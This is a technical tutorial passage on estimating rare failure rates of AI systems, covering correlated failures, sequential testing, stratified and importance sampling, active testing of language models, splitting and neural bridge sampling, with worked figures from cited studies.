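Failures can also cluster in time. A self-driving car that misreads one road sign in fog may misread the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with two quantities: the overall failure probability $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that one failure follows another. (Here $\lambda$ is a probability, not a rate per hour.) The chance of $n$ successes in a row is

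$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If the outcomes are independent, $\lambda = x$ and the formula reduces to $(1-x)^n$. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands then has a 5% chance of getting through a test of 2,995 demands without a failure. If half of all failures are immediately followed by another, the chance is 22%, and if nine in ten are, it is 74%. The overall failure rate is the same in all three cases, but when failures come in longer runs, there are fewer runs, so a test is more likely to miss them all. Independence is a defensible assumption when demands are rare and the system resets between them, but is hard to defend for consecutive seconds of one drive.

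### Stopping when the result looks good

A team plans 2,995 trials to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and one trial fails. The team keeps testing, reaches 4,742 trials with no further failure, and reports a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000. The calculation would be correct if the team had planned 4,742 trials from the start. But the team would have stopped and declared success at 2,995 trials if none had failed, so a bad system had two chances to pass.

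For a system that fails at exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing at the first stage is 5%. Adding the second stage raises it to 7.6%, and adding a third, at 6,294 trials with two failures allowed, raises it to 9.4%. A team willing to continue through four failures has about a 12% chance of reporting a bound that is too low. If the team can continue indefinitely, it will eventually pass.

Several methods let an assessor check the results after every trial without this error. One is a one-sided form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The assessor chooses the rate to rule out, $p_0$, and a lower rate that is plausible for the system, $p_1$. A score starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by $(1-p_1)/(1-p_0)$, which is slightly more than 1, and each failure multiplies it by $p_1/p_0$, which is less than 1. The assessor may stop and declare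 the rate below $p_0$ as soon as the score reaches 20.

To see why this works, suppose the true rate is exactly $p_0$. The expected multiplier on each trial is

$$p_0\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_0)\cdot\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} = p_1 + (1-p_1) = 1,$$

so the score behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts. If the true rate is higher than $p_0$, the game is unfavourable and the chance is lower still. The probability of a false declaration is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often the assessor looks.

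With $p_0$ at 1 in 1,000 and $p_1$ at 1 in 10,000, the score reaches 20 after 3,327 trials if there are no failures, 5,885 if there is one, and 8,443 if there are two. The fixed plan needs 2,995 trials if nothing fails, so being able to check the results at any time takes about 11% more trials in that case. The assessor must choose $p_0$ and $p_1$ before the first trial. A poor choice of $p_1$ lengthens the test but does not make a false declaration more likely.

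## Choosing which cases to label from a fixed pool

A hospital that runs a classifier on every scan soon has tens of thousands of inputs and outputs on record, but checking whether the classifier was right is expensive. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, give the example of a scan whose diagnosis only a biopsy can confirm. The assessor can therefore label only a few cases, where labeling a case means deciding whether the system failed on it. If failures are rare, nearly all the cases in a random sample will be successes.

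The record usually contains clues about which cases are failures, such as the classifier's confidence. Several sampling designs use these clues to get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. These designs estimate the failure rate in the pool, so the pool should be a random draw from the operational profile. If such a pool has 100,000 cases and a failure rate of 0.59%, that rate estimates the operational rate with a standard error of only about 0.02 percentage points.

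### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the assessor divides the pool into strata, labels a random sample from each, and reweights the results by the strata's shares of the pool. If stratum $h$ has share $W_h$, failure rate $\theta_h$ and $n_h$ labels, and the pool is much larger than the sample, the variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,\theta_h(1-\theta_h)}{n_h}.$$

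Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the labels equal to its share of the pool. Neyman allocation minimises the variance by making $n_h$ proportional to $W_h\sqrt{\theta_h(1-\theta_h)}$, so large strata and strata with mixed outcomes get more labels.

Suppose a classifier is confident on 90% of the pool, where it fails 0.1% of the time, and unsure on the other 10%, where it fails 5% of the time. Its overall failure rate is 0.59%. With 2,000 labels, the designs compare as follows.

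| Design | Labels: confident, unsure | Failures found, on average | Standard error (percentage points) | Labels needed to match 2,000 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 1,800, 200 | 12 | 0.171 | 2,000 |
| Proportional | 1,800, 200 | 12 | 0.168 | 1,926 |
| Neyman | 1,132, 868 | 45 | 0.112 | 861 |

Proportional allocation lowers the variance by less than 4%, while Neyman allocation cuts it by a factor of 2.3. Proportional allocation removes only the variance due to differences between the strata's failure rates. That variance is a small part of the total here, because 95% of cases succeed even in the unsure stratum.

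Stratification can achieve much more when failures are common and easy to predict. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested it on image-classification tasks, grouping images by the predicted chance that the model would classify them correctly. The gain in precision ranged from none to about tenfold, depending on the task. A tenfold gain requires strata in which nearly every case fails or nearly every case succeeds.

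### When the assumed failure rates are wrong

Neyman allocation depends on failure rates that the assessor does not yet know. For the same example, the next table shows the variance relative to simple random sampling when the assessor guesses these rates wrongly. An assessor who assumes a failure rate of 0.1% in the confident stratum and 5% in the other gives 57% of the labels to the confident stratum. One who assumes 0.01% and 5% gives it 29%.

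| Actual rates: confident, unsure | Proportional | 57% of labels to confident | 29% of labels to confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5% | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 1%, 5% | 0.99 | 1.11 | 2.04 |
| 0.59%, 0.59% | 1.00 | 1.45 | 2.79 |

The estimate remains unbiased in every case because it weights each stratum by its actual share of the pool. But if the classifier's confidence is uninformative, as in the last row, the second assessor's estimate has nearly three times the variance of one from a simple random sample. Proportional allocation is never worse than simple random sampling in a large pool, so Fogliato and colleagues recommend it as the default. They reserve Neyman allocation for calibrated predictions, where cases with a predicted 5% chance of failure fail about 5% of the time.

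Estimating the rates from a small pilot sample can also go wrong. A pilot of 50 labels from the confident stratum has a 95% chance of containing no failures. The estimated variance there is then zero, so the formula assigns the stratum no further labels, and the final estimate centres on 0.50% instead of 0.59%.

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, compared ways of allocating labels in a simulated pool of 100,000 cases, divided into five strata whose error rates ranged from 2% to 35%. Using a pilot sample to estimate the variances gave squared errors up to 38 times those of an allocation based on the true variances. Updating the estimates after every label, and always labelling next in the stratum with the largest estimated improvement, gave squared errors up to 79 times as large. Giving every stratum the same number of labels never gave more than 1.5 times.

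Their remedy is a form of Thompson sampling, which makes choices by drawing from a probability distribution over the unknown quantities. Before each label, the program draws a plausible variance for every stratum and picks the stratum where one more label would help most if those variances were correct. A stratum with few labels has a wide distribution, so the program sometimes draws a high variance for it and labels another case from it. The squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal. When 2,000 labels were allocated across a real pool of online comments, the ideal allocation assigned 703 to the fifth of comments on which the classifier was least confident. Thompson sampling assigned 695 to that fifth, and the greedy rule assigned 1,506.

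### Sampling with unequal probabilities

Instead of forming strata, the assessor can give every case its own selection probability. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of drawing case $i$ on each of $n$ draws, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the system failed on it and 0 if not. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator divides each observation by its selection probability:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i\in\text{sample}} \frac{z_i}{\pi_i},$$

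where $N$ is the size of the pool. A case that was twice as likely to come up counts half as much. The average contribution of a draw is $\sum_i \pi_i \cdot z_i/(N\pi_i) = \sum_i z_i/N$, which is the pool's failure rate, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every case has some chance of selection. When no case can come up twice, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does the same with the probability that a case enters the sample at all. Importance sampling applies this correction to cases drawn from a generator instead of a fixed pool.

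If $q_i$, the predicted probability of failure, is right for every case, the variance of one draw's contribution is $\sum_i q_i/(N^2\pi_i) - \theta^2$. This is smallest when $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{q_i}$, which in the example above cuts the variance by a factor of 2.3, about as much as Neyman allocation. Making $\pi_i$ proportional to $q_i$ itself finds many more failures than simple random sampling, but the estimate is no more precise, because setting $\pi_i = q_i/(N\theta)$ turns the variance into $\theta(1-\theta)$, the same as for a simple random draw. In the example, 2,000 labels would reveal about 85 failures instead of 12, but each failure in the unsure stratum would count as only 0.12 of a failure, and each one in the confident stratum as 5.9.

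The main danger is a failure whose predicted probability was close to zero. If that probability was 1 in 100,000, the failure would count as 590 failures and raise the estimate by nearly 30 percentage points. A simple safeguard is to toss a coin before each draw and, on heads, pick a case uniformly at random. No case can then count as more than two cases, so the variance is at most about twice that of simple random sampling.

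### Signals that predict failure

The easiest signal to obtain is the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. "Surprise" measures compare the activity of its neurons on a new input with their activity on the training data, either by the distance to the nearest training examples or by how rarely such activity occurred in training. For a model that outputs a number, such as a steering angle, testers can also train a second network to reproduce the inputs. Inputs that it reproduces badly are probably unfamiliar.

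Li and colleagues tested stratifying cases by confidence on networks that recognise handwritten digits. They put the 80% of cases with the highest confidence in one stratum, the next 10% in a second and the last 10% in a third, and gave the strata 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels. When the networks suited the data, the estimate's variance was 0.20 to 0.38 times that of simple random sampling. They then trained three networks on data with two digits' labels swapped, such as 8 and 0, and the variance rose to between 2.9 and 3.8 times that of simple random sampling.

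If confidence is unrelated to failure, the relative variance is $0.8^2/0.2 + 0.1^2/0.4 + 0.1^2/0.4 = 3.25$, which explains the size of this loss. Because the confidence comes from the system under test, confident errors direct labels away from the cases that fail. For example, a network that has learned to call every 8 a 0 will be confident when it does so, and many of its failures will then be in the stratum with the fewest labels.

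Their alternative, cross-entropy sampling, uses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. The aim is a sample in which these outputs are distributed as they are in the whole pool:

1. Divide each neuron's output range into 20 sections.
2. Draw 30 cases at random.
3. Draw 300 random groups of five cases, and add the group that brings the sample's distribution over the sections closest to the pool's, as measured by cross-entropy averaged over the neurons.
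4. Repeat step 3 until the budget runs out, then report the plain proportion of failures.

Across 20 experiments with digits, photographs and driving images, the variance was 0.375 to 0.708 times that of simple random sampling. The method kept its advantage on the networks with swapped labels. However, it does not give the selection probability of each case, so the assessor cannot correct for any bias in the selection.

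Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, wanted the labels to reveal many failures as well as the failure rate, so that developers could learn from them. Their method, DeepEST, draws its first case at random. After that, it follows a signal with probability 0.8, moving towards suspicious cases once it has drawn one, and draws at random with probability 0.2. At each step it estimates the failure rate as

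$$\frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\text{failures found so far} + \frac{y_i}{q_i}\Bigr),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the new case is a failure and $q_i$ is here the probability with which the method selected it. The new case stands in for the whole unlabelled remainder. The final estimate is the average over all the steps.

The comparison used five pairs of model and dataset, with 200 labels and 30 repetitions. On the most accurate model, which failed on 95 of 10,000 digits, simple random sampling found 1.9 failures on average and DeepEST guided by confidence found 44.6. But this variant was less precise than simple random sampling on all five pairs, and its squared error was seven times as large on one. A variant that combined confidence with distance from the training data did better. Its squared error was smaller than that of simple random sampling by factors of 8 and 17 on the two digit models and 2.8 on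 a third model, but 1.5 and 2 times as large on the other two. These ratios are rough because they come from only 30 repetitions.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) made a wider comparison, testing eight designs on eleven models with 50 to 800 labels. Stratified sampling with Neyman allocation ranked among the three most precise designs in 22 of 24 comparisons, and simple random sampling did so in 12, although many of the differences were not statistically significant. On the digit data, drawing cases in proportion to the classifier's lack of confidence found about 70 failures in 200 labels, against 15 for simple random sampling. One design, which used the signal to choose a stratum and then drew a case from it at random, gave estimates that jumped whenever the model had failed with high confidence. Cross-entropy sampling also did poorly on photographs in 100 classes.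 For two of the three models, its error was not lowest at the largest sample size, as one would expect if the selection were biased.

### Active testing

*Active Testing* (Kossen et al., 2021) introduced a method of the same name that uses a surrogate, a second model that usually takes less compute, to predict the correct answer for every unlabelled case. The assessor compares these predictions with the system's outputs to calculate the system's expected loss on each case, a measure of how wrong it is likely to be. The assessor then draws the next case to label at random, with probability proportional to that expected loss. In the original version, the assessor also trains the surrogate on each new label.

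The selection probabilities change after every draw, so the estimator needs a different weight at each step. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a weight that depends on how likely the selected case was. For the $m$th of $M$ labels, let $u_m$ be the probability that a uniform draw from the $N-m+1$ remaining cases would have picked that case, divided by the probability with which the method picked it. The weight is then a weighted average of $u_m$ and 1:

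$$v_m = \frac{(N-M)\,u_m + (M-m)}{N-m}.$$

If all the remaining cases were equally likely to be chosen, $u_m = 1$ and the weight is 1. If the chosen case was twice as likely to be chosen as it would have been with equal chances, $u_m$ is one half and the weight is about one half in a large pool. The average of the weighted losses is unbiased.

Retraining a surrogate after every label would take too much computation for large language models. Berrada and colleagues instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then left the surrogate unchanged. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model with 70 billion. On four text-classification tasks with up to 400 labels, the method reduced estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random selection. One combination did badly on a set of film reviews because some of the data was wrongly labelled.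 Of the 45 reviews with the highest losses, 75% were mislabelled, and the method tended to select the mislabelled ones.

Those results are for the average logarithmic loss, which grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer, and may not apply to a failure rate. When every outcome is either right or wrong, the expected loss is the predicted probability of failure, and sampling in proportion to this probability gains nothing. Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error of a single run by resampling its weighted losses. Like any bootstrap, this gives an estimated error of zero for a failure rate when the sample contains no failures.

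Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried versions of the weighted estimator on models that write out their answers, and none beat simple random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They blame the weights, which become very large when the surrogate is sure of an answer that the tested model gets wrong. Their own method returns to strata. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the program groups the answers by meaning and calculates how evenly they are spread (the semantic entropy). Questions with ten matching answers form one stratum, and the rest form four more. The number of labels in each is

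$$m_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right),$$

where $N_h$ is the number of questions in the stratum and $p_h$ is the average share of the most common answer. The square root is never above 0.5, so no question is more than 1.67 times as likely to get a label as any other. This limits the harm from a misleading surrogate.

| Benchmark | Random labels | Labels with the method | Saving |
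|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving was 22.9%. In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, the method had 83.7% of the squared error of simple random sampling, compared with 91.4% for proportional allocation. Using the tested model's true variances to allocate the sample lowered this only to 82.8%, so knowing the variances better could have helped little with these strata. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Liu and colleagues note that open-ended answers are harder, because grading errors can hide errors in the estimate. They also discuss AcTracer, a rival method that relies on the model's internal states. Commercial services do not usually expose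 these states, and AcTracer's estimates are not guaranteed to be unbiased.

### When simple random sampling is the better choice

Neyman allocation is a poor choice for an assessor who expects no failures and wants an upper bound. If 2,000 random labels contain no failures, the 95% bound is 0.15%. In the earlier example, Neyman allocation puts only 1,132 of the 2,000 labels in the confident stratum. If none of the 2,000 is a failure, the data are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.26% in that stratum, so the overall bound is $0.9 \times 0.26\% = 0.24\%$. Proportional allocation keeps the bound at 0.15%.

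Simple random sampling is also safer when the system has moved to a new setting and nobody has checked that its confidence still predicts its failures. In the experiments on digits, a good signal reduced the number of labels needed by 60% to 80%, while a bad one roughly tripled the variance. The assessor cannot tell whether the signal is good or bad without labelling some cases where the system is confident.

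A sample chosen for one purpose may work poorly for others. Labels concentrated on likely misdiagnoses give little information about a different kind of failure, or about a group of patients for whom the classifier is usually confident. Morikawa and colleagues advise setting a minimum number of labels for each stratum and deciding in advance which groups to report on. A random sample can also be used to answer questions that arise after labelling has begun.

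For small tests, the number of labels saved may not justify the extra work. On GPQA-Diamond, the method saved eight labels, but the surrogate had to answer all 198 questions ten times. An assessor who already has a random sample can still use predictions, by averaging the predicted failure rate over the whole pool and adding the sample's average value of outcome minus prediction. Fogliato and colleagues found that this estimate was never less precise than the proportion of failures in the sample when the predictions were calibrated, but was sometimes substantially worse when they were not.

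## Sampling rare failures over inputs and simulated scenarios

A pool of recorded cases may contain no failures. If a system fails once in 100,000 uses, a random pool of 50,000 cases has a 61% chance of containing none. But testers with a driving simulator or a prompt template can generate new inputs at will. They can produce difficult cases far more often than ordinary use would, then correct the estimated failure rate for this oversampling.

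### The importance sampling estimator

In importance sampling, testers draw $n$ inputs from a proposal distribution $g(x)$ instead of the operational profile $Op(x)$. Each input gets the weight $w(x) = Op(x)/g(x)$, so an input that the proposal makes ten times as common counts a tenth as much. If $I(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{Op(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

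The average contribution of one draw is

$$\sum_x g(x)\,I(x)\,\frac{Op(x)}{g(x)} = \sum_x I(x)\,Op(x) = \theta,$$

so the estimate is unbiased. The cancellation works only if $g(x)$ is above zero for every failing input that can occur in operation. This is the support condition. If the proposal can never produce some of the failures, the estimate leaves them out, however many inputs the testers draw.

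The variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_x \frac{I(x)\,Op(x)^2}{g(x)} - \theta^2\right].$$

The ideal proposal is $g^*(x) = I(x)\,Op(x)/\theta$, which draws only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in operation. Every draw then contributes exactly $\theta$, so the variance is zero. Testers cannot use this proposal, because writing it down requires knowing the failure rate and every failing input, but they can try to approximate it.

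If input $x$ fails only with probability $q(x)$, $q(x)$ replaces $I(x)$ in the variance formula. The best proposal is proportional to $Op(x)\sqrt{q(x)}$, the same square-root rule as for a fixed pool. When every input fails with the same small probability, the best proposal is the operational profile itself, so no proposal beats direct sampling. Importance sampling helps when a few inputs account for most of the failures.

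A simulated car might crash in 5% of the scenarios where another vehicle cuts in less than 5 metres ahead, and in no others. If these close cut-ins make up 0.1% of operation, the crash rate is 5 in 100,000. If testers use close cut-ins for half of their scenarios, 10,000 simulations contain about 250 crashes, compared with 0.5 on average under direct sampling. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002/10,000, or 5 in 100,000. Its standard error is about 6% of the rate. Direct sampling would need 5.1 million simulations for the same standard error.

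Suppose the car also crashes in 1 in 100,000 of the other scenarios, which raises the true rate to 6 in 100,000. These scenarios are about half as common under the proposal as in operation, so a crash in one of them has a weight of almost 2. In 95% of tests no such crash occurs, and the estimate centres on 5 in 100,000. Most of the remaining tests contain one, which raises the estimate to about 25 in 100,000. The variance, which was 513 times lower than with direct sampling, is now only 3 times lower.

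### Effective sample size and defensive mixing

Testers often summarise the weights by the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i \bar w_i^2$, where $\bar w_i$ is a draw's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) notes that this size lies between 1, when a single draw has all the weight, and $n$, when the weights are equal. According to *Importance Sampling* (2015), the number of draws needed grows in proportion to one measure of the distance between the two distributions, the chi-squared divergence, and exponentially with another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

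When estimating a failure rate, testers should calculate the effective sample size from the weights of the failures alone. In the first version of the cut-in example, using all 10,000 weights gives an effective sample size of about 5,000, although the estimate is as precise as one from 5.1 million direct trials. The 250 crashes have equal weights, so their effective sample size is 250, and $1/\sqrt{250}$ correctly gives a relative error of about 6%. In the second version, a single crash of weight 2 among the 250 reduces the effective sample size to 1.6, which is a clear warning. But in the 95% of tests without such a crash, it stays at about 250, so there is no warning.

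Long simulations make extreme weights more likely. When testers alter the disturbance at every time step, the run's weight is the product of the ratios at each step, as *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out. If each of 100 steps has a ratio of 1.1, the run has a weight of about 13,800.

Defensive mixing prevents this by drawing a fraction $\lambda$ of the inputs from the original profile:

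$$g_\lambda(x) = (1-\lambda)\,g(x) + \lambda\,Op(x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{Op(x)}{g_\lambda(x)} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

The coin toss used earlier to protect samples from a fixed pool is the case $\lambda = 1/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, no weight can exceed 10, and the variance is at most about ten times that of direct sampling. Mixing also ensures that the support condition holds, because the original profile can produce every input that occurs in operation.

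### The cross-entropy method

Testers rarely know in advance where the failures are, so the cross-entropy method learns a proposal distribution from earlier failures. It searches a chosen family of distributions for the one closest to the ideal proposal in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied it to language models. ("Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000.) Their inputs were school arithmetic problems generated from templates with blanks for names, numbers and fractions, and their operational profile made every combination equally likely. The method has a separate table of probabilities for each blank:

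1. Start with every value of every blank equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems from the current tables, run the model on them and keep the failures. If there are none, leave the tables unchanged and draw again.
3. Weight each failure by its probability under the original profile divided by its probability under the current tables.
4. For each value of each blank, calculate its share of the weighted failures.
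5. Move each table a tenth of the way towards these shares. Small steps prevent a few chance failures from dominating the proposal.
6. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 5, mix the result with the original profile.
7. Draw from the mixture and calculate the importance sampling estimate, with an interval based on its sample variance.

In one template, the question is how many of a juggler's balls are blue, and the fraction of blue balls can take 31 values. The fraction was 2/7 in 82% of the failures for gpt-oss-20b-low, while the original profile gives 2/7 a probability of 3.2%. If 2/7 accounts for 82% of the weighted failures in every round, its probability rises to 11% after the first round and about 55% after the tenth.

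The tables change only if the first rounds contain some failures. At a failure rate of 0.03%, a batch of 500 problems has an 86% chance of containing none. In a driving simulator, testers can avoid this problem by using a graded measure, such as the smallest gap between two cars. They first learn a proposal for gaps under 10 metres, then use it to find gaps under 5 metres, and keep lowering the threshold until they reach collisions.

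### What the five-nines study measured

Kim and colleagues tested three models on nine templates with about 100,000 problems each. A trial was a majority vote over several responses to the same problem, and it failed if the winning answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

The failures clustered heavily around particular numbers in the problems. On the juggling template, gpt-oss-20b-low sometimes calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a recipe problem with a given ratio of sugar to water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures came when the water term was 1, and the model often unnecessarily converted cups to teaspoons. On a harvest problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved a field with an area of 35.

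The table shows how many times more problems direct sampling needed than importance sampling to produce an interval of the same width. Importance sampling took a tenth of its draws from the original profile.

| Model and template | 4 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes | Failure rate with 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, harvest | 1.1 | 2.8 | 156 | 0.095% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fish length | 3.7 | 6.5 | 16.4 | 0.061% |
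| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, popcorn | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, popcorn | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.6% |

The factor of 156 is exceptional, as most of the others were between 1 and 17. Voting increases the gain because it removes occasional errors but leaves those on problems the model usually gets wrong. This moves the probability $q(x)$ towards 0 or 1, so the failures concentrate on fewer inputs. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well for single responses, which most users receive.

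The estimates showed differences between models that looked equally good. On the fish-length template with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b-low failed on 0.0254% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 0.0614%, which is 2.4 times as often. In a direct sample of 1,000 problems, either model would most likely have made no mistakes.

Despite the title, no positive failure rate in the study was as low as 1 in 100,000; the lowest was about 17 in 100,000. Nine of the 27 pairs of model and template had no failures at the smaller numbers of votes, so the method had no failures to use as data. To save computation, Kim and colleagues generated 16 to 40 responses to each problem, then simulated votes by redrawing from them. Where they found no failures, they reported an upper limit of 0.00053%, which treats a million redraws as a million fresh trials. Redrawing adds no information about responses the model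 has not yet given, so that limit is too optimistic.

### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting, which engineers also call subset simulation, does not need a proposal distribution. It writes the probability of a rare failure as a product of larger probabilities. For example, a collision requires the gap between two cars to fall below 10 metres, then 5, then 2, then half a metre. If one run in ten reaches the first level, and one in ten of the runs at each level reaches the next, the collision probability is

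$$P(<10)\,P(<5 \mid <10)\,P(<2 \mid <5)\,P(<0.5 \mid <2)\,P(\text{hit} \mid <0.5) = 0.1^5 = 0.00001.$$

The testers start with, say, 20,000 random runs and keep the 10% with the smallest gaps. The largest gap among these runs becomes the threshold. The testers copy the kept runs and make random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that takes the gap above the threshold. The changes follow a rule (Markov chain Monte Carlo) that, given enough steps, produces runs below the threshold in the same relative proportions as in operation. The testers then keep the 10% of the new runs with the smallest gaps and repeat.

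With five levels, the example takes about 100,000 runs. The standard error would be about 5% of the rate if the runs at each level were independent, but it is larger because copies of the same run resemble each other. Direct sampling would produce one collision on average in 100,000 runs, and would need 10 million runs to reduce the standard error to 10% of the rate.

Splitting needs a score for how close each run came to failure, and a score that suits one kind of failure can miss another. The gap between cars is a useful score for rear-end collisions. But if the car also sometimes drives through red lights on empty roads, the first threshold on that gap removes nearly all of those runs.

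In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn the score from labelled examples. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list is to the lists for known failures. On misclassified handwritten digits, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with a conventional score the researchers had tuned.

They also estimated how often users would get a language model to violate its safety policy, when at least 1 in 1,000 users was trying to do so. The estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so we can't conclude from this that the estimates were accurate to within 2.6%. The method also needed labelled violations in advance to build the score and to correct for its mistakes.

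### Neural bridge sampling

Splitting discards every run on the wrong side of a threshold. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), replace the thresholds with a gradual penalty. Let $s(x)$ be a safety score and let the system fail when $s(x) \le \gamma$. The method samples from a sequence of distributions proportional to

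$$Op(x)\,\exp\bigl(-\beta_k \max(0,\, s(x)-\gamma)\bigr).$$

With $\beta_0 = 0$, this distribution is the operational profile. As $\beta_k$ rises, safe scenarios become less likely, with safer ones penalized more, until most samples are failures. The failure rate is the product of the fractions of total probability that remain after each increase in the penalty, with a final correction for the samples that are still safe.

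To move between distributions, the program resamples the scenarios by their new weights, then adjusts them using the gradient of $s(x)$, which points towards more dangerous scenarios. It estimates each ratio from samples of both neighbouring distributions. This "bridge" estimate is accurate only if the two distributions overlap, so a neural network increases the overlap by mapping each set of samples towards the same bell-shaped distribution. For a failure rate $p$, the computation needed for a given relative accuracy grows roughly with $(\log p)^2$, compared with $1/p$ for direct sampling.

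Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations and repeated each test ten times. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error as a percentage of the true rate.

| Simulated system | Failure rate | Direct sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Landing rocket, first design | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
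| Landing rocket, second design | 24 in 100,000 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing car, AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 in 100,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car, WorldModelRacer | about 0.95 in 100,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did worse than direct sampling on the hill-climbing car because the failures formed a thin, irregular region that small random changes did not explore well. Other researchers had formally proved that this car's controller would succeed from every starting position in a given range, but only if the car started at rest. A small random starting speed was enough to cause the failures.

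The two racing programs had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but AttentionAgentRacer was about 2.6 times as likely to score below 150. Even with neural bridge sampling, the errors in the estimated failure rates were a third to a half as large as the rates themselves. The simulator did not supply gradients, so Sinha and colleagues approximated them with a surrogate model fitted to earlier simulations.

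### Estimating the rate from a surrogate

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* gives the surrogate a larger role. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the probability of failure at every point and how uncertain that prediction is. In each round, the program chooses three new tests by different rules:

- Test where the surrogate is most uncertain, with a preference for situations that are common in operation.
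- Test near the predicted boundary between success and failure.
- Test a random situation from the predicted failure region, drawn in proportion to its probability in operation.

The main trial tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The inputs were the glide angle and the distance to the runway, and a flight simulator drew the image for each pair. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests. The estimated operational failure rate was 0.58%, so 999 direct samples would have contained about 6 failures.

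The program calculated that 0.58% from the surrogate. It divided the two inputs into a grid of 500 by 500 points, used the surrogate to predict which points were failures, and added up the operational probability of those points. This avoids random sampling error, but any region the surrogate misclassifies makes the estimate wrong, and the true rate was not available for comparison. The method suits systems with few inputs, because the number of grid points multiplies with each added input and the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests.

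An example with two separate square failure regions showed why the program needs all three rules. With 90 tests, using all three gave an average error of 3.6% of the true failure rate. Testing only near predicted boundaries gave an error of 94%, because the program could refine the edge of one region without looking for the other.

### When the proposal misses a failure region

The same mistake can ruin an importance sampling estimate without visible signs. Suppose a system has two failure regions. In operation, region A has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and region B 9 in 100,000, so the true failure rate is 10 in 100,000. The testers' search finds only A.

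They run 10,000 simulations, half drawn from region A and half from the original profile. The first half gives 5,000 failures, each with a weight of about 0.00002. If no failure from B appears in the other half, the estimate is 1 in 100,000, with a 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.02 in 100,000. This estimate is ten times too low, even though its apparent error is only 2%.

Defensive mixing makes the estimate unbiased, but most single tests still make the system look much safer than it is. The 5,000 draws from the original profile contain 0.45 failures from B on average, so 64% of tests contain none and leave B out of the estimate. Another 29% contain exactly one, which has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to 21 in 100,000, about twice the true rate.

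In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved that this can happen with a standard choice of proposal. In their example, the system fails if a single normally distributed disturbance is very large in either direction. If the limits are 4 standard deviations each way, the failure rate is 6.3 in 100,000. A proposal centred on +4 produces a value below −4 only about 6 times in $10^{16}$ draws. The support condition holds, but in practice the estimate is half the true rate and the sample variance doesn't reveal the error.

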